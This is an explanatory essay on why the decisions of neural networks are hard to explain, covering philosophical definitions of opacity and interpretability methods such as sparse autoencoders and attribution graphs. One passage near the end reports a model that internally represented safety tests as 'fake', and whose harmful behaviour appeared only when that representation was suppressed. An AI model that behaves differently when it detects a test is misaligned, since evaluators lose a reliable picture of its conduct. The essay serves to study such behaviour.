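# Limits of explaining the decisions of learned models, compared with the opacity of expert judgement

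## What it means to explain a decision, and what makes a process opaque

A process is epistemically opaque to a person who cannot know all the steps or factors that bear on whether its result is right. Philosophers of science adopted the term to describe computer simulations and later extended it to learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted by training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. The judgement of skilled people is opaque in much the same sense.

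Suppose that a radiologist and a neural network, a kind of learned model, both mark the same chest scan as suspicious. The radiologist can point to a patch in the upper corner, but she cannot list everything about it that made her suspicious, or name the past patients from whom she learned to see it that way. The network's makers can print out and read every multiplication that led to its output, and still may be unable to explain why it marked the scan "suspicious" and not "clear". Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have all studied how far anyone can explain such decisions, and how much an explanation matters to a person who has to act on them.

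### How a network decides

A scan enters the network as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot in the image. The network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result that depends on the sum. The weights make up most of the network's parameters. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes the simplest case, the perceptron of 1958, which is a single unit that outputs 1 if its weighted sum is over a threshold and 0 otherwise.

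Suppose a perceptron receives two numbers about a patch, 0.8 for its density and 0.5 for the raggedness of its edge. The weights are 2 and 3, and the threshold is 3. The weighted sum is 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.1, which exceeds the threshold, so the output is 1, which the developers chose to read as "suspicious".

Training sets the weights, which usually start as random numbers. The training procedure feeds in a scan for which the developers have the right answer, compares the network's output with that answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If a biopsy showed the patch above to be harmless, a simple rule would subtract 0.2 times each input from its weight. The weight of 2 would become 1.84, the weight of 3 would become 2.9, and the patch's weighted sum would fall to 2.922, below the threshold.

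According to Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, current language and vision models have millions or billions of parameters, and training adjusts them on small batches of examples in a particular order, often with several passes over the data. No one writes down a rule for, say, tumours at any stage. The finished network has only its parameters, and it computes each output by applying them to an input.

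### What "why?" can ask for

People who ask why a network marked a scan may want to know different things. A doctor may want to know which parts of the image mattered. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know which internal steps ran. Someone who suspects that the network learned a faulty pattern from its training data will ask which examples shaped those steps. The patient mostly wants to know whether the decision is right.

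An answer to one of these questions often leaves the others open. Creel gives an example from Google, where researchers ran an image-recognition network in reverse to produce pictures it would class as dumbbells, and the pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers learned from this which inputs mattered, and they could make a good guess that perhaps every dumbbell in the training data had an arm holding it. They did not learn which units to alter, and Creel notes that researchers with such a problem typically retrain the system on better examples without altering its internal workings. Tracing a decision back to particular training examples is also less reliable than it sounds. Søgaard points out that if two networks start from different random weights and train on the same data in the same order, different examples will influence them.

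Explanations also vary in quality in several ways. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision, rather than just giving a plausible story. It is complete if it includes everything that made a difference, and intelligible if the person who receives it can follow it.

A toy program shows how these differ. It flags a scan when the density of a patch is above 0.7 and the patient is over 50. It has flagged the scan of a 61-year-old with a patch of density 0.8.

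- "The density was 0.8" is faithful and intelligible but incomplete, since the age mattered too.
- "The density was 0.8, the patient is 61, and she smokes" leaves nothing out and anyone can follow it, but it is unfaithful, because the program has no input for smoking.
- "The patch had the shape of a tumour" is intelligible and nothing else.
- The program's full machine code is faithful and complete, and hardly any doctor could read it. A single instruction copied out of that code is only faithful. The whole code with a bogus instruction slipped in is only complete.

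Many practical methods trade one of these qualities for another. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, produces post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or a simpler stand-in model supplies after the decision. It probes a model with inputs close to the case at hand and fits a short weighted sum to the outputs. For a medical system, the result might list "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the factors behind a diagnosis of flu. Creel observes that such a system weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors and never builds the short sum that LIME displays. She still considers LIME useful because it picks out features that are relevant to the particular decision and can expose odd correlations. But a doctor would be wrong to take the list as a description of how the system works.

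Søgaard writes the trade-off as a minimisation problem. Let $y_i^o$ be the original network's output on case $i$, $y_i^a$ the output of a stand-in model with parameters $\theta^a$, and $\ell$ a measure of the mismatch between the two. The best stand-in is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{i \le n} \ell(y_i^a, y_i^o) + \lambda \lVert \theta^a \rVert_0$$

where the last term counts the stand-in's non-zero parameters and $\lambda$ sets how much brevity is worth. A larger $\lambda$ buys a shorter account at the price of more mismatch. Note that the formula compares outputs only. A stand-in could match the network on every case and still get there by another route, so a perfect score would not make it a faithful explanation in the sense defined above.

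### Opaque to whom, and when

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. His 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* calls the path from the initial to the final state of many simulations opaque because most of its steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Beisbart 2021, *Opacity thought through*). *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) gives a general definition. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

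So opacity is always relative to someone, and the weaker kind is also relative to a time. A network can be opaque to the patient and less so to the engineer, and further research can make it less opaque. Which elements count as relevant can also depend on the person. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs and another finds too trivial to include. The essential kind of opacity depends on fixed limits. Humphreys thinks that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because nobody can examine and justify every element of the computation.

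Beisbart finds it unclear what the definition counts as an "element". If elements are large, such as the whole solution of a set of equations for one moment, they are plainly relevant, but there are few enough for a scientist to know. If they are tiny, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition fits ordinary usage better and makes it easier to compare a network with a radiologist, since neither is wholly opaque or wholly transparent.

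Neither definition mentions machines. Crooked Timber (2026) points out that opacity in Humphreys's sense also applies to self-knowledge, since people can track the inputs and outputs of many of their own brain processes without access to what happens in between.

Opacity also has different sources, which call for different remedies. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* distinguishes three: secrecy, when a company or government withholds how a system works; lack of training, when the information is open but readers don't have the skills to use it; and scale, when the computation involves so many interacting numbers that it does not match human styles of reasoning. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, gives an example of secrecy in which a bank tells an applicant only that "the system has decided", although it could find out the reasons. Disclosure would cure secrecy and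 education would help with the lack of skill, but neither does much about scale. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* says that Burrell never defines opacity, and that the opacity of scale is a variant of what Humphreys had in mind.

Creel sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what a knowledgeable user can fail to know. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

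- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. A climate model can lack it even though people wrote every line, because years of ad hoc patches have muddied what the whole computes.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code brings that algorithm about. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard cosmology packages and compared the results, they uncovered coding errors that the field had not noticed.
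- **Run transparency** is knowledge of one particular run, with its actual hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope that hangs from a balloon, and no amount of reading the code will reveal it.

Each of these can be present without the others, so Creel disagrees with Humphreys, who suggested in 2004 that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. She replies that examining a long program this way could take longer than a human life, and that even a person who finished might not understand how the steps work together or how much each contributed. If a network is small enough, an observer who has the weights can trace every unit's response to a new image and predict the classification. Creel still classes the network as functionally opaque, because the observer does not know why it got the image right.

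### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard asks which property of networks makes them opaque. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from its training data.

In his test, he adds a single property to a model that everybody agrees is transparent and checks whether the model turns opaque. He starts with either of two small models that a person can work out by hand. The first is a decision tree, a nest of if-else rules that could, for example, put red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1 and everything else in class 0. The second is a Naive Bayes classifier, which takes from the training data how common each feature is in each class and combines these frequencies into a probability.

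Size is enough to make a model inference-opaque. No reader can keep track of a decision tree with a million nested rules. This is less obvious for Naive Bayes, whose parameters do not interact and can be examined one at a time, but Søgaard argues that often no short list of them accounts for the decision. In a 50-word film review, four positive words may outweigh two negative ones, and in a 100-word review, eight may outweigh four. As reviews get longer, the number of words that matter exceeds what short-term memory can hold. Size is not enough to make a model training-opaque, however, because each parameter of even a huge Naive Bayes model is still a simple statistic of the whole data set.

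Calculating with continuous quantities instead of discrete symbols produces neither kind of opacity, though many writers blame it for the opacity of neural networks. Naive Bayes already works with probabilities, and a rule such as "taller than six feet and older than 15" is easy to understand.

A model is nonlinear if its output does not change in constant proportion to its input. Even decision trees are nonlinear. The typical unit in a modern network follows one straight line below a cut-off and another above it, as a simple tax schedule does. Søgaard chains two such functions. The first returns 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and x otherwise. The second multiplies that result by 4 and adds 3 if the result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A reader can work out that the chain gives x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. Long chains are too hard to work out, but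 that difficulty comes from their size.

The units in a network's middle layers do not stand for anything that a person named in advance. Søgaard compares them to compound quantities in physics, such as mass, which is volume times density. A decision tree with a node for mass is no harder to read than one without it. A unit that mixes thousands of inputs is harder to read, but again because of the number of inputs.

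In incremental training, the order of the examples matters, as the perceptron from earlier shows. Suppose it again starts with weights 2 and 3 and a threshold fixed at 3. Patch A (0.8, 0.5) is harmless, and patch B (0.9, 0.42) is malignant. The rule subtracts 0.2 times each input after a false alarm, adds the same amount after a miss, and does nothing after a correct answer. If A comes first, the weights fall to 1.84 and 2.9; the perceptron then misses B, and they rise to 2.02 and 2.984. If B comes first, the perceptron gets it right and the weights stay the same until A lowers them to 1.84 and 2.9. After one pass over identical data, one perceptron marks both patches as suspicious and the other marks neither. With thousands of examples and no record of their order, nobody can say how even two weights came to have their values. Incremental training therefore suffices for training-opacity,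 except with algorithms that are guaranteed to reach the same model whatever the order, such as the decision-tree method ID5R. It doesn't affect inference-opacity, because a network that got the same weights from a random draw would be exactly as easy or hard to read.

Søgaard argues against the idea that networks are opaque because they have all these properties together. He points out that some networks lack one or another of them, and that small models remain readable even when they combine incremental training with parameters that have no fixed meaning. He hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque, but concedes that he has no proof that size is the only source of this opacity.

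More recent work challenges that hypothesis. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks and meant as hard tests for researchers who study the inner workings of networks. 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release, reports that the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. In a post that also circulated under the heading *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, ARC's researchers doubted that the field was close to fully understanding the models. This does not quite refute Søgaard, because "full understanding" is a stricter standard than his, and he could reply that a thousand parameters is already large for human short-term memory. But if "small" means a few dozen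 parameters, the hypothesis covers almost no model that anyone uses.

Søgaard also applies both definitions to people. He imagines Mary, a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She gives the same diagnosis to Eric, who has them too. Mary may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her, and a medical board has no way to find out. No one has a record of which patients she saw or in what order. A developer can print every computation a network performs and, if they plan ahead, store its training history. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than humans. That seems right about access, but a printout that no expert can use still leaves a large network inference-opaque by his own definition. For now, the network's advantage is mostly that researchers might later learn more from the printout.

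Explaining a belief means saying how someone came to hold it, while justifying it means giving grounds for thinking it true. Müller argues that people who ask "why?" about a decision that affects them want such grounds and not just causes. A flawless causal account of Mary's diagnosis might trace it entirely to Eric's eyebrows and give no reason to think it correct. Conversely, a long run of correct diagnoses might justify trusting the next one even if nobody can explain it, as philosophers called reliabilists hold.

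## What can be recovered from inside a trained network

Researchers can try to explain a trained network from the outside, by comparing its inputs with its outputs, or from the inside, by working out what its parts compute. They can also avoid the problem by building a model that people can understand from the start.

### Explanations from outside, and Rudin's objection

Some post-hoc methods estimate how much each part of an input affects the network's output. A researcher can grey out one small patch of a chest scan at a time, record how far the network's score for "suspicious" drops, and colour the patches that cause the largest drops. Others, like LIME, fit a simple model that approximates the network's behaviour on inputs similar to the case in question.

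The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to both practices in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her main objection is that a stand-in shows only how the model might work. If the stand-in matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user can't tell which ones those are. A stand-in can also imitate the original's results while using different information. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that some US courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. An analyst could imitate its scores with a formula that includes race and conclude that COMPAS uses race, when it might use only age and criminal record, which correlate with race.

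Maps of important inputs show which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two such maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the maps look nearly the same.

She proposes using models that people can read instead. For the reoffending problem, she gives a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, and argues that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and readability. Her case is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, such as age and prior offences, which a language model lacks because it starts from raw text.

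Later work found that making language models readable has a drawback. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes networks trained at OpenAI to have very few connections. These were transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and its MLP layers process the information at each position with units called neurons. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest networks, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was not zero.

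The researchers tested the networks on 20 small tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that can still do the task when every other part is frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks with the same overall prediction error.

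The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One early neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Near the end of the string, an attention step uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which determines the closing mark. When the researchers disabled the few parts in such circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed.

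The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One network tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The network did fail on long lists, and so did dense networks of similar ability. This is better evidence than a plausible diagram, because the researchers used their account of the mechanism to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

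However, for a given total size, networks with fewer connections predict text less well. Larger networks ease the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They describe such networks as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the leading models.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) are more hopeful in *Sparse Transformer*. They limit how many neurons can be active at once, but not the number of connections. They trained 35 small networks on children's stories and fitted a formula to the results. According to the formula, cutting the active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 does not reduce accuracy if the layer is made about 2.3 times as wide. Nobody knows whether this holds for networks thousands of times larger.

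### Why single neurons mix meanings

Most models in use are dense, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually have to study them in that form. A typical neuron in a language model is active for several unrelated things, which complicates the obvious approach of studying individual neurons. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

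Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three topics. Text about dogs produces the activity (1, 0), text about rain produces (0, 1), and text about taxes produces (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for both dogs and taxes, so a researcher who watches only that neuron sees a meaningless mixture. The two neurons together still separate the topics, as long as a text is rarely about more than one of them.

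Korznikov and colleagues produced this kind of mixing on purpose by training a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers, whose neurons mostly had clear meanings. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activity of a layer as a sum of a few features from a long list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form:

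$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activity on one token, written as a list of numbers. The matrix $W_{enc}$ and the offsets $b_{enc}$ turn it into a much longer list $z$, which has one entry for each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero and allows no negative ones. $W_{dec}$ holds one pattern of activity per feature. Adding up these patterns in the proportions given by $z$, plus the offsets $b_{dec}$, produces the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training minimises

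$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{reg}(z)$$

The first term is the squared difference between the real activity and the reconstruction. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises the use of many features. In a common version, $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ is the sum of the entries of $z$. Another version drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries of $z$.

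In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with three features can reconstruct the activity (0.7, 0.7) exactly, either with the tax feature at strength 1 or with the dog and rain features at 0.7 each. The penalty is $\alpha$ for the tax feature alone and $1.4\alpha$ for the pair, so training favours the tax feature. But a text about a dog in the rain could have produced the same activity. The preference for few features is an assumption about how networks represent things, and measuring the reconstruction error does not test it.

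Training does not label the features, so researchers label each one by reading the passages where it is most active, or by asking another language model to describe what those passages have in common.

### From Dallas to Austin

An autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in the network but not how they lead to an answer. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two papers on a method for tracing how they do. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. One of the prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The network might compute the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas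 and Austin.

The method begins with a transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what an MLP layer will put out from what goes in, so its features can take over the layer's work. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

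Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the estimated output of layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ is the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the patterns that those features add to layer $\ell$. Training again penalises both the error and the use of many features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 of which were active on each token.

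Replacing the neurons with these features gives a *replacement model*. It is an approximation. For Haiku, the average reconstruction error was 21.7%, and in an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add the difference back at every layer and position as an "error node", and fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The corrected model's output matches the original exactly, but partly because of error nodes that nobody can interpret.

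With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum, which the researchers draw as an *attribution graph*. The nodes are features, words of the prompt, error nodes and possible outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. To take invented numbers, suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from "say a capital", 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 directly from "Dallas", and 0.5 from an error node. Its input is 4.0, and half of that comes from "Texas".

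Real graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, then group features with related meanings by hand. In the simplified Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital". Both paths lead to "say Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin", bypassing the "Texas" step.

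This graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" made the "Texas" features less active but hardly changed "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku gave completions that were not capitals.

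Then they took the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt, while inhibiting "Texas". Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so this is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step. It does not show how much of the original answer came through that step and how much through the memorised link. The tests are also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually change whole groups of features together, try several layers, and report the layer with the largest effect.

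### How much the graphs recover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging a tool they had built, and they say its success rate is difficult to quantify precisely. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Two scores measure how much remains unexplained. The *completeness score* is roughly the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features or words rather than error nodes. In the invented example, the "say Austin" feature gets 3.5 of its 4.0 units this way, or 87.5%. The *replacement score* is the share of influence from prompt to output that travels along paths with no error node. It is stricter because losses compound at each step. If every node in a three-step chain gets 87.5% of its input from features, only about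 67% of the influence gets through.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, the graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With transcoders that each cover only one layer, the replacement score for the same prompt fell to 0.37. Removing nodes to make a graph readable also lowers completeness, which fell from 0.87 to 0.70 on another prompt when the graph was cut from 236 nodes to 55.

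Results from 2026 are somewhat higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open software library for this method, reports completeness scores of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs over 100 prompts, and the best scores 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement. The papers use different models, prompts and numbers of active features, so these figures don't establish a trend.

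A high score doesn't mean that anybody understands the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from ordinary neurons and notes that a graph with all of them has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph leaves nothing out, but it brings back the original problem of neurons that mix meanings. The scores are informative only together with the number of features used and some check that people can interpret those features.

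The scores also don't show whether the replacement model works in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for a single link than for a long chain of links.

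### Reading words the model does not write

Anthropic took a different approach in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces for a wider audience, looks for activity that tends to make a model produce a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$ the method computes

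$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{final,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

The fraction measures how a small change in the activity $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the activity at the last layer, at the same or a later position $t'$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over positions and 1,000 prompts. A researcher multiplies the activity on a new prompt by $J_\ell$, passes the result through the model's output step, and gets a ranked list of words.

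On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts that need an unstated middle step. The swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

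These word-linked patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activity, but that share can understate their effect on the answer. In a related test on 90 prompts, the researchers split the activity representing the middle step into its word-linked part and the remainder. Swapping the small word-linked part changed the answer to the new target in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept it from influencing the word-linked part.

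But much of a model's processing doesn't depend on these patterns. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one while a model was processing a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French but continued it in fluent Spanish. The method also has trouble with concepts that have no single-token name. It seems good at exposing the middle steps of deliberate inference, but it reveals much less about routine processing.

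### Where the explanations break down

Attribution graphs do not explain why a model attends to some tokens rather than others. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention layers, whose patterns the method holds fixed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, still lists attention routing among the things these graphs do not explain.

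Tracing also works poorly on unusual prompts. When the researchers sent a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace why the model refused. Graphs also show only active features by default, although inactive ones can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default and are suppressed when it recognises a famous name. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, a researcher has to know why those features were off.

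The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. With about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in more than one run. They conclude that features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

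To find out which features fail to recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly all runs, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing these unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features also tended to track surface details such as word fragments. The gap between 30% and 75% probably reflects differences in the models, numbers of features and matching methods.

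The unstable features change individually from run to run, but together they cover much the same region of activity each time. So part of the problem is that several descriptions fit equally well. Suppose a layer's activity on some text is (3, 1). With the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description is three of the first plus one of the second. With the features (1, 1) and (1, −1), it is two of the first plus one of the second. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so neither can be preferred on reconstruction accuracy or a simple count of features.

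A readable label doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which autoencoders trained on untrained transformers with random weights still produced features with plausible descriptions.

The small networks that Korznikov and colleagues trained allow a more direct check, because their true units are known. They gave an autoencoder and a transcoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. The average cosine similarity between each true output pattern and its closest match was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. Transcoders are the better tool, but even they recovered the units only approximately under these favourable conditions.

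Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists this splitting among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that never activate.

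Interventions, such as switching off part of a model, can also mislead. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes models with many separate groups of parts that do exactly the same thing, and cases in which other parts compensated for one that researchers had switched off. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that a part is unimportant. A large effect can be misleading too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted the song by disturbing other circuits downstream.

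Hu and colleagues propose five principles for moving from such observations to claims about mechanisms. All five are based on the idea that results depend on how researchers measure.

1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Separate information that is present in a network from information that the network uses.
3. Separate the finding that a part makes a difference from an account of what it does.
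4. Work out how the parts depend on one another, as well as what each does.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions and training runs, and reconsider the choice of unit in that light.

The Dallas case does well on the second principle, because swapping the "Texas" features changed the answer. It is weaker on the third. Lindsey and colleagues mention that one of their "Texas" features is active on text about the state's law and government. The swap is compatible with two accounts of these features. They may pick out a state so that later layers can look up its capital, or they may favour anything Texan while "say a capital" narrows the choice. A researcher would have to find and test a case where the two accounts predict different results. On the fourth principle, the graph shows the two-step route and the shortcut but does not establish their relative importance. Testing the fifth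 would require repeating the analysis with newly trained transcoders. Given the results on autoencoders, the individual features might well change even if the step through Texas remained.

### Full reverse engineering or useful parts

Researchers disagree about how much of this has to be solved. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research programmes, including an ambitious one, in which researchers try to understand the mechanism completely, and a pragmatic one, in which they judge interpretability by whether it helps with a concrete safety task.

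The argument for seeking a complete understanding of a network is that partial knowledge leaves room for surprises. A researcher who understood every part could say how the network would behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Gao and colleagues state this as their ultimate goal, and their bracket-counting circuit shows the benefit on a small scale. Size makes the goal difficult to reach. ARC has yet to fully understand all of its tiny AlgZoo networks, and Lindsey and colleagues found that a faithful description of even simple responses from Haiku seems to need an overwhelmingly large graph. Mathematical proofs also show that some short explanations cannot be complete.

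A partial explanation is enough for the pragmatic programme if it finds something that behavioural tests miss. The July 2026 work on unspoken words includes an example. During safety tests, the word lists for some prompts contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model was representing the situation as a test. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, harmful behaviour sometimes appeared that the ordinary test had not revealed. They found this even though most of the model remained unexplained.

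It is much harder to show in this way that a model has no fault. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss the computation that mattered for safety, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks, and say it is not yet clear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. For now the pragmatic programme has the better record, mostly in finding particular mechanisms and faults. Assurance that nothing important is missing still requires something closer to the ambitious programme, which has so far succeeded only on very small networks and narrow tasks.

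## Proofs that a short explanation cannot be complete

No tool can give a complete short explanation of every rule, because there are far more rules than short texts. Better tools might still recover more from inside a network than researchers can today.

### More rules than texts

A yes-or-no rule on 20 binary inputs, such as 20 symptoms that a patient either has or lacks, gives an answer for each of the $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A table with one bit per combination specifies the rule completely, and since each bit can be 0 or 1, there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ different rules.

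If an explanation may be up to 10,000 bits long, about 200 words of ordinary text, there are fewer than $2^{10{,}001}$ possible explanations. Even if each described a different rule, they would cover at most one rule in $2^{1{,}038{,}575}$. Describing a typical rule takes about a million bits.

Allowing an explanation to be approximate hardly helps with typical rules. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) extends the counting argument to texts that get only three quarters of the combinations right. Any given text will match a random rule on about half of the combinations. The chance that it matches on three quarters or more is at most $e^{-131{,}072}$, and the chance that any text of up to 10,000 bits does so is below 1 in $2^{179{,}000}$. The argument holds at 10,000 bits, but Rao states the result for texts almost as long as the full table, which is too strong. A text a little over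 half that length could list half of the answers and give the more common answer for all the rest, which would make it right at least three quarters of the time.

Learned rules, however, have structure that typical rules lack. "Flag the patient if at least 11 of the 20 symptoms are present" fits on one line. A network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each takes about 16,000 bits to write down, plus a description of its layout, so the rule it computes is far simpler than a typical one. A proof about a learned model therefore needs a measure of complexity that applies to a single rule.

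### The shortest program

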